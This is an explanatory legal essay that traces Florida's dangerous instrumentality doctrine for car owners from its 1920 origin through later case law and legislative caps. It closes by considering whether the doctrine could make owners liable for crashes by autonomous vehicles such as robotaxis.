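# Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine as a model for AI owner and operator liability

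## What is the dangerous instrumentality doctrine, and why did Florida apply it to cars?

Under Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine, an owner who entrusts a dangerous machine to another person is liable for injuries that person causes by using it negligently. Florida's judges created the rule, and since 1920 they have applied it mainly to cars. If a woman lends her car to a neighbour who runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist can sue her as well as the neighbour. She can be held liable even if she was at home, the neighbour had driven for thirty years without an accident, and the car was well maintained. Legislators have since capped what many owners pay, but the rule remains. Proposals to hold the owner or operator of an AI system liable for its harms, without proof that the owner was careless, would apply a similar rule.

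Under the law of civil wrongs, the neighbour is liable for negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take and thereby harming someone who was owed that care. Strict liability does not depend on any fault of the person held liable. Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong. Its most familiar form is respondeat superior ("let the superior answer"), which makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. A bakery is liable if its driver hits a cyclist while delivering bread, but generally not if he hits one on a private trip.

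Negligent entrustment makes owners liable for their own fault in handing a machine to someone they knew, or should have known, was unfit to use it. It would apply if the neighbour had turned up drunk to collect the keys. Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products, so the cyclist could sue the manufacturer if badly designed brakes had failed. Under the Florida doctrine, the owner's liability is vicarious because it depends on the driver's wrong, and strict because it does not require any wrong by the owner.

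### The cashier's errand

The rule came out of a collision in Pensacola in April 1914. Elliott Barrow, the cashier of the Southern Cotton Oil Company, used its car to drive from the mill on the edge of the city into town, where he did the company's banking and shipping and got his lunch. Justice Ellis (1917) set out the undisputed facts in *Anderson v. Southern Cotton Oil Co*. After lunch that day, Barrow went to pick up a young woman and drive her to her job instead of returning to the mill. He had often done this before, and the local manager knew and had not objected. This time she asked him to fetch her raincoat from a nearby house. On the way there, he hit Louis Anderson, who was riding a motorcycle, and broke his leg.

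Respondeat superior fits these facts badly, because fetching a friend's raincoat is not part of a cashier's job. The trial judge agreed and directed a verdict for the company instead of letting the jury decide. Anderson appealed, and in 1917 the Florida Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury trial. Justice Whitfield, writing for the majority, reasoned that a person who owns something "peculiarly dangerous in its operation" cannot authorise others to use it on public roads without being liable for its negligent use. But he also relied on the fact that Barrow was in town on company business that day and had not wholly abandoned it, so the decision could be read as a slight extension of ordinary employer liability. Ellis dissented, arguing that nobody would think of holding the company liable if a stranger had paid Barrow to run an errand in the car, and that the only difference here was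 that Barrow's reward was sentimental.

At the second trial the jury awarded Anderson $7,500, and this time the company appealed. It conceded that Barrow had driven negligently, so the only question was whether the company, as the car's owner, had to pay. In *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Florida Supreme Court held by three votes to two that it did. Chief Justice Browne accepted that Barrow had been on purely personal business but thought this made no difference. When the company asked for a rehearing, the majority explained that Barrow had been negligent within the scope of his authority to use the car, whether or not he was within the scope of his employment.

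### The court's reasoning

The company's lawyers complained that the judges were passing a "judicial statute". Browne replied that the court was applying an old principle to a new machine. Courts had long held people to an exceptional duty over things that carry extraordinary risk. The first were fire, flood-water and poisons. An English court added loaded firearms in 1816, and courts later added explosives, then locomotives, streetcars and the push-cars that railway crews ran along the tracks.

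The argument rested mainly on railway cases, because judges in those cases had already dealt with employees who misused machines for their own purposes. Browne relied most on *Barmore v. Vicksburg, Shreveport & Pacific Railway*, a Mississippi decision about a railway tricycle. The Mississippi judges had held that an employer who puts a dangerous appliance in a servant's custody cannot transfer responsibility for it to the servant. The employer still owes the duty to the public, and if the servant performs that duty badly, the employer has failed in it. On that view, it hardly matters whether the servant was on the employer's errand or his own.

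This extends the argument only to employees, but a car owner may lend the car to anyone. Whitfield's concurring opinion, which the majority adopted, made owners liable for anyone who uses their car on the roads with permission. Browne's closing paragraphs were less clear. Carpenter (1952), in *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine*, a note in the University of Florida's law review, doubted that they applied beyond master and servant, and later judges spent years settling the question.

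Browne still had to show that a car belonged in the same class as a locomotive. A leading treatise said it did not, and its first edition had noted that cars caused five of the 3,482 deaths reported to Chicago's coroner in 1905. The Florida Supreme Court cited newer figures. In Cook County, which contains Chicago, cars killed 420 people in 1919 and railways killed 208. Across the United States in 1918, the census counted 7,525 deaths from cars and 8,610 from railways. These figures are slightly weaker evidence than Browne wanted. The National Safety Council, which supplied some of them, remarked that deaths were rising almost exactly in proportion to the number of cars, which suggests that each car was about as dangerous as before. Even so, the growing number of deaths may be enough to justify a rule about who should bear the losses.

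Browne also relied on Florida's legislation. By 1917 the state required owners to register their cars and display number plates, and it regulated brakes, lights and speed. Professional chauffeurs had to pass an examination and wear a badge. Browne thought lawmakers would not have regulated a harmless machine this way. Courts everywhere had upheld such laws because cars endanger the public, and he could not see why cars should count as dangerous for regulation but not for an injured person's lawsuit. But a legislature that regulated owners in such detail, without making them pay for a borrower's negligence, may have meant to leave the law on that liability unchanged.

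Ellis dissented again, on much the same ground. He allowed that there might be "cogent reasons" for the wider liability but argued that the legislature should impose it. He also objected that Anderson had sued on the theory that Barrow was acting as the company's servant, and that the court was now deciding the case on a theory the parties had not litigated at trial.

Another concern was that victims would go unpaid. Browne quoted an 1852 United States Supreme Court decision, also about a railway. The justices had warned that if a company could escape liability by showing that its servant had disobeyed orders, the injured person's remedy would usually be "illusive". Justice Couriel (2023), in *Emerson v. Lambert*, a modern account of the doctrine by the same Florida court, connected that warning with the state of insurance at the time. Florida did not require motorists to carry insurance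 until 1947, when it passed its first financial responsibility law. A cashier who broke a man's leg in 1914 might have had no money to compensate him, while the cashier's employer owned a mill.

The 1920 opinion gives this justification little space, but later judges relied on it much more. By the time Justice Grimes wrote *Kraemer v. General Motors Acceptance Corp* (1990), it had become the main one: the doctrine exists to provide compensation for "the carnage on our roads", and the owner, who creates the danger by handing over the car, is in the best position to make sure the money is available. Compulsory insurance had not solved the problem. In *Kraemer*, a borrowed car had killed a woman, and its insurance had lapsed because the man who leased it had stopped paying.

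### What an injured person must prove

The doctrine covers only certain machines, and judges, not jurors, decide which ones qualify. Whitfield gave them their test when he pointed to the "weight, speed and mechanism" of motor vehicles, and he extended it to anything "produced by human skill" that materially increases the hazards of travel on public roads. According to Justia's summary of *Rippy v. Shepard*, a 2012 Florida Supreme Court decision, a farm tractor qualifies.

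The defendant must have a property interest in the machine. Normally that means legal title, though a bailee (someone who temporarily holds another's property, such as a borrower or renter) can sometimes be liable too.

The claimant must also show entrustment, meaning that the owner consented, expressly or by implication, to another's use of the machine beyond the owner's immediate control. The consent can be very loose. In the case Couriel decided, a father testified that any family member old enough to drive was free to take a spare key. He could not say whether he had spoken to his son about the car on the day of the accident, but the general permission was enough. Florida law once made entrustment even easier to prove. Carpenter cites a statute under which proof of who owned the car and who was driving it raised a presumption of liability, which the owner then had to rebut.

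Finally, the person using the machine must have been negligent, and that negligence must have caused the injury. In its oldest form, the law of dangerous things made their keeper pay even if nobody had been careless, and the victim's own carelessness was no defence. Courts kept the requirement of negligence when they carried the idea over into the law of employers and servants, which is why Carpenter called the label "somewhat of a misnomer". If the neighbour on her way to the grocer is driving with proper care, and a child runs out too late for anyone to stop, the neighbour isn't liable, so the owner isn't either. The victim's conduct also counts. In *Emerson*, the jurors put a quarter of the fault on the injured motorcyclist.

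The owner's liability is strict, but only once the claimant has proved that someone else was at fault. That condition is hard to apply when software does the driving. The owner's own conduct matters so little that claims about it can be redundant. In a 1977 case described in The Florida Bar's journal, the plaintiff accused a trucking firm of careless hiring, and the appeal court held that this claim added nothing to the firm's existing liability for its driver's negligence.

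### Why other states refused

The best argument against calling a car a dangerous instrumentality is still one that a Georgia judge made thirteen years before Florida decided the question. Percy Pybus, who was nineteen, had hit and killed a boy on an Atlanta street while driving Martin Amorous's car. The boy's mother sued Amorous, and her lawyers urged the court to treat cars like ferocious animals, whose keepers are liable for the harm they do. Judge Powell (1907), in *Lewis v. Amorous*, replied that the danger was "the ferocity of those who drive them". Pybus was old enough to know what he was doing and had already been convicted of involuntary manslaughter. The court held that Amorous was too remote from the death to be liable for it.

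Browne answered in 1920 that what mattered was that a car was peculiarly dangerous in its use, and that nobody had claimed a parked car was dangerous. Wild animals and explosives can hurt people on their own, but a locomotive in its shed or a car in a garage is, he wrote, almost as harmless as a canary. He said the courts that refused to call cars dangerous had been looking at "a machine at rest".

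This deals with the phrase "dangerous in itself", which most courts were using, but it does not fully answer Powell, who had agreed that cars are dangerous when running. The Mississippi judges in *Barmore* had admitted that axes and scythes, like many things, are dangerous when badly used, yet no court would make an employer pay merely for handing them out. The judges proposed to ask instead whether a thing is liable to do serious injury when people operate it in the ordinary way for its intended purpose. A car passes that test, but many other tools might too. Since Florida requires a negligent driver in every case, its judges in effect accept Powell's account of how people get hurt. They disagree with him about who should pay, and hold the owner responsible because he gave the driver the power to do the damage.

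Hardly any other court was persuaded. The most telling refusal came from Mississippi, whose law Browne had borrowed. A gas company's foreman had taken one of its trucks to carry children to an Easter egg hunt, and a collision on the trip did $66.50 of damage to a Mrs Ferguson's car. In *Vicksburg Gas Co. v. Ferguson*, Judge Anderson (1925) held that the company owed her nothing. He distinguished *Barmore* on the ground that the tricycle had gone out on the railway's own business, and he quoted a treatise that called Florida's 1917 ruling "revolutionary". He also observed, correctly, that many inventions once thought dangerous in themselves had greatly benefited mankind, but that has little to do with whether they injure people. Two of his colleagues dissented and would have followed *Barmore*. One of them would have applied the doctrine to heavy commercial trucks even if the court would not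 extend it to family cars.

Judges elsewhere who declined to apply the doctrine to cars mostly reasoned that a car was not the sort of thing the old rule had ever covered. Carpenter reports this reasoning from Connecticut, Kansas, Washington and Mississippi. These judges faced the same problem of unpaid victims, so some held owners liable for lending their cars to drunks, and some adopted a "family-purpose" doctrine, which stretched agency law to make a parent who owned the car pay for a child's driving.

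Several legislatures went further and passed owner-consent statutes, which make a car's owner liable for the negligence of anyone driving it with permission. Carpenter lists California, Idaho, Iowa, Michigan, New York and the District of Columbia. New York's statute covered negligent driving "in the business of such owner or otherwise", and the words "or otherwise" would have covered the case of Barrow and the raincoat. Owners could limit their liability somewhat more under these statutes than the broad language of the Florida cases seemed to allow. A Michigan court honoured an owner's condition that only certain named people could drive, and a New York court honoured a limit on where the car could go.

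Couriel wrote in 2023 that Florida was still the only state using the dangerous instrumentality doctrine to hold car owners responsible. But in states with owner-consent statutes, an injured cyclist can also recover from the owner who lent the car. Legislatures created the rule in those states, as Ellis had wanted Florida's legislature to do.

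## How far does the owner's liability reach, and what limits it?

Over the next four decades, Florida's courts held owners liable for more and more drivers, including some whom the owner had expressly forbidden to drive, whereas the Michigan court had honoured an owner's conditions.

The 1920 decision concerned an employee. In *Herr v. Butler* (1931), the Florida Supreme Court applied it to a man whose adult son had borrowed his car while visiting from out of state. The judges thought it made no difference that the father gained nothing from the loan. In *Lynch v. Walker* (1947), the court held a rental agency liable for a customer's driving. Two cases from the early 1950s arose from a single rental. A man had let his wife drive the car, though his rental agreement did not provide for a second driver, and she injured someone. The court held the agency liable in one case and the husband in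 the other, because he was a bailee who had passed the car on.

Rental firms tried to limit their liability by contract. In *Susco Car Rental System v. Leonard* (1959), the customer had promised to be the only driver, but someone else was driving at the time of the accident, and the firm was still liable. As Couriel recounts, the court held that the only consent that matters is consent to use of the car beyond the owner's immediate control. The customer's promise might matter between him and the firm, but it could not affect the injured person's claim.

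Courts still apply that reasoning. In *Maureen Kiffer v. Travis Joseph Bozik and Ferreira Construction, Inc* (Artau, 2025), a construction company had given a car to an assistant project manager, who had signed documents promising not to drive it under the influence of alcohol. On his way home one evening, he drank several large beers at a filling station, drove on and ran into the back of Kiffer's car. The trial judge ruled for the company, treating the breach of its policy as a kind of theft. The appeal court reversed, because a ban on drink-driving did not cancel the company's consent to his having the car. Judge Artau contrasted this with a 1996 case in which the owner had told the driver never to take the car out alone. That owner was not liable because he or she had not entrusted the car to the driver.

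### Title without control, and control without title

An owner who wants to avoid the liability has to give up title to the car, even if he never uses it. Robert Christensen bought a car in 2003 as a gift for his wife, whom he was divorcing, and put both their names on the title. He had no key, never used the car and could not get into the garage where she kept it. Twenty-two months later she hit and killed a man with it. A jury found that Christensen was not really an owner, but Justice Lewis (2014), in *Robert L. Christensen v. Mary Jo Bowen*, held that he was one as a matter of law because, as co-owner, he could have sold the car or taken possession of it, even though he had done neither.

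This is a harsh result for a man who thought he had given the car away. Lewis argued that people who apply for joint title commit themselves to each other's judgement, which seems a strained description of a divorcing couple. He made a better, practical argument that a title certificate is easy to check, and that many accident cases would turn into disputes about ownership if owners could escape liability by testifying about their private intentions.

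Louis Gallina was in nearly the opposite position. He and his wife had test-driven a car, bought it with joint funds for their daughters and kept it at the family home, but the title was in his wife's name alone. Their eighteen-year-old daughter Angelina crashed it and injured Michael Aurbach. The jury found that Gallina "owned or had the right to control" the car. In *Aurbach v. Gallina*, Justice Pariente (2000) held that he was not liable, because a father's general authority is not a property interest. That authority may also be weak, since Gallina testified that he didn't think his adult daughter would have listened if he had forbidden her to drive. Parents without a property interest can be liable in one situation, under a statute that applies to whoever signs a minor's application for a driving licence, and only until the child comes of age.

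Paying a car's running costs does not make someone its owner either. In the Florida Supreme Court's *Foremost Dairies of the South v. Godwin* (1946), a dairy had paid for the repairs, licence, tyres and fuel of a car that its bill collector owned and drove. The doctrine did not apply to the dairy because the car was not its own. In all these cases, liability requires a legal right over the car, and practical influence over the driver is not enough. Judges make a narrow exception for sellers who have handed the car to the buyer and keep the title only as security for the price, or because the paperwork is unfinished. In one case, a seller objected to an eighteen-year-old signing the finance papers, so his aunt took title for him. The court refused to extend the exception to her, even though she had nothing to do with the car afterwards except to insure it.

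### Repair shops, thieves and cars used as weapons

An owner who leaves a car at a garage is not liable if a mechanic drives it negligently. Chief Justice England (1978) settled this in *Castillo v. Bickley*, a case about a repairman's careless road test. The stronger reason for the exception is that the garage takes charge of the car for its own business, and is better placed than the customer to prevent an accident or insure against it. The usual explanation, that the owner rarely has any authority over how a repair business operates the car, is weaker because the same is true of a rental firm once the customer has driven off. A motorist who hands the keys to a garage has also consented to use of the car beyond his immediate control. An owner who does control the test drive, or who is careless in some other way, can still be liable.

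Theft also ends the owner's liability, even if the owner handed over the keys willingly. In February 1985, two people used a stolen credit card to rent a car from Hertz. Police told Hertz about the fraud twelve days later, and the company reported the car stolen in April, after sending the certified letters that police required. Eleven days after that report, an alleged participant in the fraud injured Billy Jackson with the car. The intermediate appeal court held Hertz liable, reasoning that liability was complete once the company had consented. Justice Overton (1993) disagreed in *Hertz Corp. v. Jackson*, reasoning that once someone has stolen a car or converted it (wrongly treated it as their own), it is no longer on the road by the owner's authority. Owners are protected even if they left the car unlocked with the keys in the ignition.

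Overton made this a question of fact for each case, and fraud in obtaining the car is only one factor. Lateness alone may not be enough. In an earlier case, a leased car crashed one day after it was due back. One clause of the contract called late return "theft by conversion", but another suggested that the firm allowed a day's grace, so the court sent the case back for trial.

Deliberate violence caused more difficulty, since the doctrine is about negligence. Under *Arthur Sager v. Madalina Blanco and Ricardo F. Blanco* (Miller, 2022), an owner is not liable when the driver uses the car as a weapon, intending to hurt someone, unless that use was reasonably foreseeable. Sager had gone to help at a domestic dispute at his neighbour Madalina Blanco's house. Her son Ricardo, who had just assaulted his girlfriend, drove off in her car, then reversed into Sager and dragged him underneath it. A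 criminal court convicted Ricardo of aggravated battery with a deadly weapon. The judge in Sager's civil case ruled that the mother could not be vicariously liable for that crime, but Judge Miller reversed the ruling.

Miller took the rule from a 2004 decision, *Burch v. Sun State Ford*. The reasoning was that an owner accepts the risks of a car's use as transport, which do not include someone ramming people with it. The exception does not apply if the owner could have foreseen the ramming. The court did not decide whether Madalina Blanco had to pay, because the parties disagreed about what she could have foreseen, and whether her son meant to hit Sager or was careless had not yet been determined in the civil case. Judge Lindsey agreed with sending the case back but objected to limiting the exception to cars used as weapons. On her reading of the court's earlier decisions, any intentional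 misconduct that the owner could not foresee should end the owner's liability.

### Golf carts, tractors and loaders

Judges have also had to decide which machines besides cars the doctrine covers. Justice Quince (2018) set out the factors in *Newton v. Caterpillar Financial Services Corporation*. One of the most important is whether the machine is a motor vehicle. Judges also consider whether people often operate it near the public, how its dangers compare with those of machines the doctrine already covers, and how heavily the legislature regulates it. No single factor is decisive, and judges may rely on common knowledge in assessing each one.

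*Meister v. Fisher* did the most to widen the list of dangerous instrumentalities. Mildred Meister had just got out of her golf cart at a country club when another player's cart hit it from behind and injured her. She sued the club, which had rented out both carts. Justice Adkins (1984) held that the doctrine applied. The legislature had defined golf carts as motor vehicles and required those on public roads to have adequate brakes, mirrors and reflectors. An expert had also testified that golf-cart accidents were of the same types as other motor accidents. It did not matter that the collision happened on a golf course, because Adkins adopted an earlier court's view that a vehicle does not stop being dangerous when its driver turns off the highway onto private land.

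Once the doctrine covered golf carts, it was difficult to exclude anything larger. In *Rippy v. Shepard* (2012), the majority accepted that tractors are used mostly on farms but pointed out that they are also used on roadsides and building sites. Justice Polston, dissenting, wondered what would not seem more dangerous than a golf cart. He complained that the doctrine had no precise standards and that its application had become arbitrary. Judges had applied it to a forklift that was not a motor vehicle under the statutes, but not to a trailer that was. They had variously considered the number of accidents, the machine's size or lifting power, where such machines usually operate, and where the particular machine was on the day of the accident.

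Quince's own case was about a construction loader that weighed 8,000 pounds and could lift 2,300 pounds to about nine and a half feet. Anthony Newton was packing down debris in a trailer when the loader's operator dropped in a tree stump, which rolled over Newton's hand and severed his middle finger. The court held, four to three, that the loader was a dangerous instrumentality and that the finance company that had leased it out was liable. The dissenters argued that the court had no jurisdiction because the lower court had applied the accepted factors to a different machine and had not contradicted any earlier decision.

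In *Festival Fun Parks, LLC v. Gooch*, Judge Taylor (2005) considered a crash at an amusement track where one go-kart had bumped another into a retaining wall, and the appeal court declined to extend the doctrine to go-karts. Witnesses testified that fewer than 3% of riders had any incident and that fewer than 1% were hurt badly enough to need an emergency room. The same court later considered all-terrain vehicles in *Salsbury v. Kapka*, where Judge Levine (2010) declined to decide whether the doctrine covers them because the trial judge had taken no evidence of how dangerous they are. The plaintiffs settled with another defendant, and the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal (2013) later recounted that the agreed order had dismissed all their claims, including the dangerous instrumentality claim.

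Levine insists on evidence while Quince relies on common knowledge, and the two approaches are hard to reconcile. Polston seems right that an owner can't predict how a court will classify a new machine. Still, almost everything on the list of dangerous instrumentalities, which includes aeroplanes, buses, forklifts and cranes, is a heavy machine that moves under a person's control. Legislators have declared that a powered shopping cart in a shop is not a dangerous instrumentality, and they have made only the operator of a boat liable unless the owner is on board.

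### What legislators took back

The Florida Legislature chose to relieve particular groups of owners, often on condition that somebody carried insurance, when it could have abolished the judge-made rule.

Companies that lease out cars for a year or more were the first to get relief from this liability, in 1986. They no longer count as owners under the doctrine if the lease requires adequate insurance. According to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis *Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (2019), a customer who buys insurance elsewhere needs at least $100,000 per person and $300,000 per accident for injuries, plus $50,000 for property damage, or $500,000 in combined coverage.

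In 1999 the legislature capped the liability of two more groups, short-term lessors and natural persons who lend a car. Each owes at most $100,000 per injured person, $300,000 per incident and $50,000 for property damage. If the driver has no insurance, or less than $500,000 of combined cover, the owner can owe up to another $500,000, but only for economic losses such as medical bills. For lessors, this extra sum shrinks by whatever the victim recovers from the driver or the driver's insurer. The Florida Senate's 2024 text of the statute has the same basic limits for people who lend their cars. The cap for natural persons does not protect a company that lets an employee drive a company car, such as the employer in the 2025 drink-driving case, and it would not protect the cotton oil company of 1920.

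Congress went further for rental businesses. The Graves Amendment, a 2005 federal law, bars states from holding a firm that rents or leases vehicles vicariously liable merely because it owns them. The firm is still liable for its own negligence or criminal wrongdoing. Carlton Fields, a law firm, notes that the Florida Supreme Court confirmed in 2011 that the federal law overrides the state's doctrine. The rental firms in *Lynch* and *Susco* would win today unless the victims could prove that the firms themselves were at fault. In the Blanco case, Lindsey warned that many of the policy arguments for the doctrine come from rental cases that federal law has superseded. The principle about consent has survived, however, and Artau quoted *Susco* at length in 2025.

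The loader decision led to another exemption within a year. Under a 2019 statute, firms that lease out construction machinery and similar equipment are not liable if the lease requires documented proof of insurance. The Florida Statutes' *Special mobile equipment* sets the minimum coverage at $250,000 per person and $500,000 per incident for injuries, with $100,000 for property damage, or $750,000 combined. The lessor keeps its immunity even if the customer lets the policy lapse. In *Kraemer*, where the insurance had also lapsed, the victim's family could seek compensation from the company that owned the leased car. Someone injured by a leased loader cannot do the same unless the lessor was itself at fault.

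These limits are odd if the aim is to put the cost on whoever can best bear it. A rental company could spread the cost of accidents across all its customers through their fees, yet it owes nothing unless it is at fault, while a parent who lends the family car for free may owe $600,000. Justice Kogan argued for almost the reverse in his dissent in the Hertz case. He would have made firms that rent cars for profit pay even after a theft, and he reserved judgement on people who simply lend them.

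Because of the caps, a negligent entrustment claim is no longer redundant, since it may be worth much more than the capped claim under the doctrine. Sager brought both claims. Madalina Blanco offered to waive her cap if he dropped the negligent entrustment claim, which could have put her son's driving history before the jury. He refused, and the appeals court let him pursue both.

### *Emerson v. Lambert*

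The most expensive dispute about title and control involved a family car. In January 2015, Kyle Lambert, twenty-one, was driving home from dinner when he hit Bruce Emerson's motorcycle and left Emerson quadriplegic. Kyle's father, Keith, held sole title to the car. His mother, Debbie, was its main driver and had let Kyle borrow it that evening.

The jury assessed Emerson's damages at $27,437,306.25 and put 75% of the fault on Kyle, which brought the recoverable amount to about $20.6 million. Deductions for medical and disability payments reduced it to $18,906,429.19. Keith, as the owner, owed the statutory maximum of $600,000, which is $100,000 plus $500,000 for economic loss. But the jury also found that his wife, Debbie, was a bailee of the car and had consented to Kyle's use of it. The cap applies to owners, whom the statute defines as those with legal title, so the trial judge entered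 judgment against her for the full $18.9 million.

The intermediate appeal court reversed, and in 2023 the Florida Supreme Court agreed by five votes to one that Debbie owed nothing. Couriel, writing for the majority, reasoned that Keith had created the danger by giving every driver in the family standing permission to use the car, and that he had accepted liability for doing so. Debbie's permission added nothing to his, and sharing a car within a family does not increase the number of people liable. Earlier judges had held bailees liable, but mainly in commercial dealings, where the parties could decide by contract who would bear the risk. Couriel also thought a judgment against Debbie would let plaintiffs evade the cap whenever relatives shared a car.

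Justice Labarga dissented, arguing that liability depends on entrusting the car to someone, not on owning it. Debbie had possession of the car as a bailee, drove it daily and was the one who decided to let Kyle have it that night. *Aurbach* had protected a father with no property interest, and Pariente had expressly left room for liability based on a bailment. Labarga added that a second defendant would help compensate people with catastrophic injuries, which was the purpose of the doctrine.

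Labarga's reading of the earlier cases is more persuasive. *Susco* and its predecessors tied liability to handing over the car, and Debbie had done that more directly than Keith. But Labarga did not explain why the parent with the weaker legal interest should owe $18 million when the legislature had limited the owner's liability to $600,000. The majority's ruling avoids that result, but it leaves Emerson with a judgment for the full sum only against a young man who may never be able to pay it.

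The ruling helps relatives whose names are not on the title but leaves titled owners' liability unchanged, so Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2023) was only partly right that Floridians who share cars with children or friends could "relax a bit." Even those relatives may be liable in some cases. Couriel wrote that the court would have faced a different case if Keith had denied giving Kyle permission, and pointed to an earlier lawsuit in which a stepfather did deny it and the driver had got the keys from her mother. In that situation the mother might be liable as a bailee, and the cap on owners' liability would not obviously protect her.

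## Does the doctrine work when software is the driver?

In all of these cases, the question was whether an owner had to pay for what a human driver had done. Some cars on Florida's roads now have no human driver. An automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving while engaged, steers and brakes them instead. *Waymo's Autonomous Vehicles Flood Miami* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, opened its Miami service to the general public in April 2026. *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa* (DeVine, 2026) reports that people in Tampa could also ride in driverless cars by September.

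Anyone hit by such a car who sues its owner under the doctrine faces two problems. First, the doctrine applies when an owner authorises "another" to use the car, in the wording that Couriel quoted in *Emerson*, and it isn't obvious that a component of the car counts as another. Second, the owner's liability is vicarious, so somebody else must have been negligent. In a passage that Pendas Law quotes in *Understanding the Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine*, the Florida Supreme Court explained that an owner who lends a car "commits himself or herself to the judgment of that driver" and accepts liability for the driver's torts. A driving system exercises something like judgement, but it cannot commit a tort because software owes no duty of care.

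As of June 2026, no Florida trial or appellate court had issued a reported decision about an injury from a fully autonomous vehicle, according to *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida* (Smatko, 2026), a note from an injury law firm.

### Who takes the negligent driver's place?

One answer is to judge the software as if it were a human driver, as Senator Thurston proposed in a Florida Senate *Committee Amendment* (2019). The owner would have been fully liable if the system "failed to perform like a reasonably prudent human operator would under similar circumstances". Jurors would judge a robotaxi that ran a red light as they would a human driver who ran one. An injured cyclist could prove the case with witnesses and video, without paying engineers to explain the code.

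Comparing software with a human driver works less well where their abilities differ. If a faulty sensor missed a pedestrian on an unlit road whom no human driver could have seen, the owner would owe nothing, even though the car should have stopped. But the owner of a system that crashes far less often than people do would still have to pay when it made a mistake no careful person would make. That seems fair, since a human driver with thirty accident-free years must still pay for a crash caused by running one red light. Senator Rouson's earlier version, a Florida Senate *Senator Amendment* (2017), covered any loss that "could have been avoided by a reasonably prudent human operator". That wording could include many collisions that are nobody's fault, because a prudent driver could, with luck, have avoided them.

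Smatko suggests that an owner who lets an automated system drive may have entrusted the car to it. This fits *Susco*'s test of consent to use beyond the owner's immediate control, because an owner who turns the system on and starts reading has given up immediate control as completely as a father who lets his son take the car. But besides entrustment, the claimant must also show that the car was driven negligently, so Smatko's idea has to be combined with the human-driver test.

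Together the two would give Florida something close to its present rule, and a court could adopt them without new legislation, though it would have to stretch the word "another". Browne made a comparable stretch in 1920 when he extended the doctrine from locomotives to cars. Ellis's objection that such changes belong to the legislature would be stronger now, because legislators have considered this change several times.

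Making the owner liable for any crash the car causes would avoid the problem of negligence altogether. Senator Cruz proposed this in another Florida Senate *Committee Amendment* (2019), which made the owner "fully liable for any damage caused by the autonomous vehicle". This goes well beyond the doctrine, which requires a negligent driver, and it would still leave disputes about causation. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces the company's account of a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach, in which a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and the bicycle flew into the front of a stationary Waymo. The Waymo's driving system was engaged and the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries, but on those facts the Waymo hardly caused the harm.

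The remaining option is to leave the owner out and let the injured person bring a products liability claim. This claim is against the company that can correct the software, but the claimant must prove a defect. For a faulty design, that usually means showing that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. In *The Road to Autonomy*, a law student's article in the San Diego Law Review, Sellwood (2017) adds that courts disagree about whether software is a product. If a car handles a junction badly and nobody can identify a better design that was available, the victim would still have a claim under the human-driver test but might not have one under products liability.

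The August 2025 verdict against Tesla shows how much can depend on this. According to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo in 2019 when it hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had Autopilot, which assists a driver but does not replace one. The claims against Tesla were for products liability. The jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). Land Line's *What does Tesla verdict mean for future of autonomous vehicles?* (2025) gives the damages as $129 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million is about $43 million, and McGee's would be about $86 million.

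In a fully automated car, nobody is in McGee's position. The owner would bear his share of the fault under the human-driver test. Under products liability, the manufacturer would bear that share if the claimant could prove a defect that covered it, and otherwise nobody would.

### What section 316.85 settles

Florida's legislature first defined the operator of an automated car in 2012, in section 316.85 of the state's statutes. Justia's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016) reproduces that version, under which the operator was whoever switched the technology on, even from outside the car. In 2019 the legislature made the automated driving system the operator whenever it is engaged, and that rule remains in the current text, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024).

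Both versions of the designation apply only "for purposes of this chapter, unless the context otherwise requires". The chapter is Florida's traffic code, and the designation solves problems that arise there. Operators must hold a licence, stay off their phones and stop to help after a crash, duties that make little sense for a passenger in a self-driving car. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2019) explains that a fully autonomous car needs no licensed operator. Its system is also excused from giving information and aid after a crash if the owner promptly calls the police or the car can alert them.

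Neither version settles who must compensate an injured person. The 2012 text identified a human in charge of the car, though it would have been hard to show that pressing a button was careless. The 2019 text no longer identified such a person. Florida Senate staff wrote in the *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2019) that responsibility would fall on the driving system, "potentially including the owner, manufacturer, or seller of the system". Software cannot pay damages, so one of those three would have to, and the staff did not explain which or on what ground. If a developer keeps ownership of the software and licenses it to car buyers, the owner of the system may not be the owner of the car.

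A defendant could argue that legislators ended the owner's liability when they made the system the operator. The opposite argument is at least as good, because the doctrine requires an operator other than the owner and the statute provides one, though only for traffic purposes. The label is weak support for either argument. In 2016 the federal road safety regulator told Google that it would interpret "driver" in its vehicle standards as the self-driving system. The agency was deciding how to apply standards written for cars with steering wheels and pedals, which has no bearing on who can owe damages, though Sellwood took the interpretation as a sign that the agency was willing to treat the system as a legal entity.

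Law firms give confident and conflicting accounts of the law. The Lesser Law Firm says the new law makes the owner legally responsible for what an autonomous vehicle does. The statute doesn't say that, and several amendments that would have added it were withdrawn or voted down. Rouson withdrew his in 2017, and Cruz withdrew hers in March 2019. That same week, a committee voted down her second version, a further Florida Senate *Committee Amendment* (2019). It would have made the owner, the manufacturer and any remote operator liable under the human-driver test, and required companies to keep, for four years, data from the five minutes before a crash. Thurston withdrew his amendment in April.

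These failures are weak evidence of what the legislature wanted. Some members may have opposed owner liability, while others may have thought the doctrine already imposed it or disliked the insurance duties in the same amendments. The legislature has also expressly exempted lessors, among others, from the doctrine, but section 316.85 has no such exemption for owners of automated cars. The better reading is that the legislature left the question to the courts.

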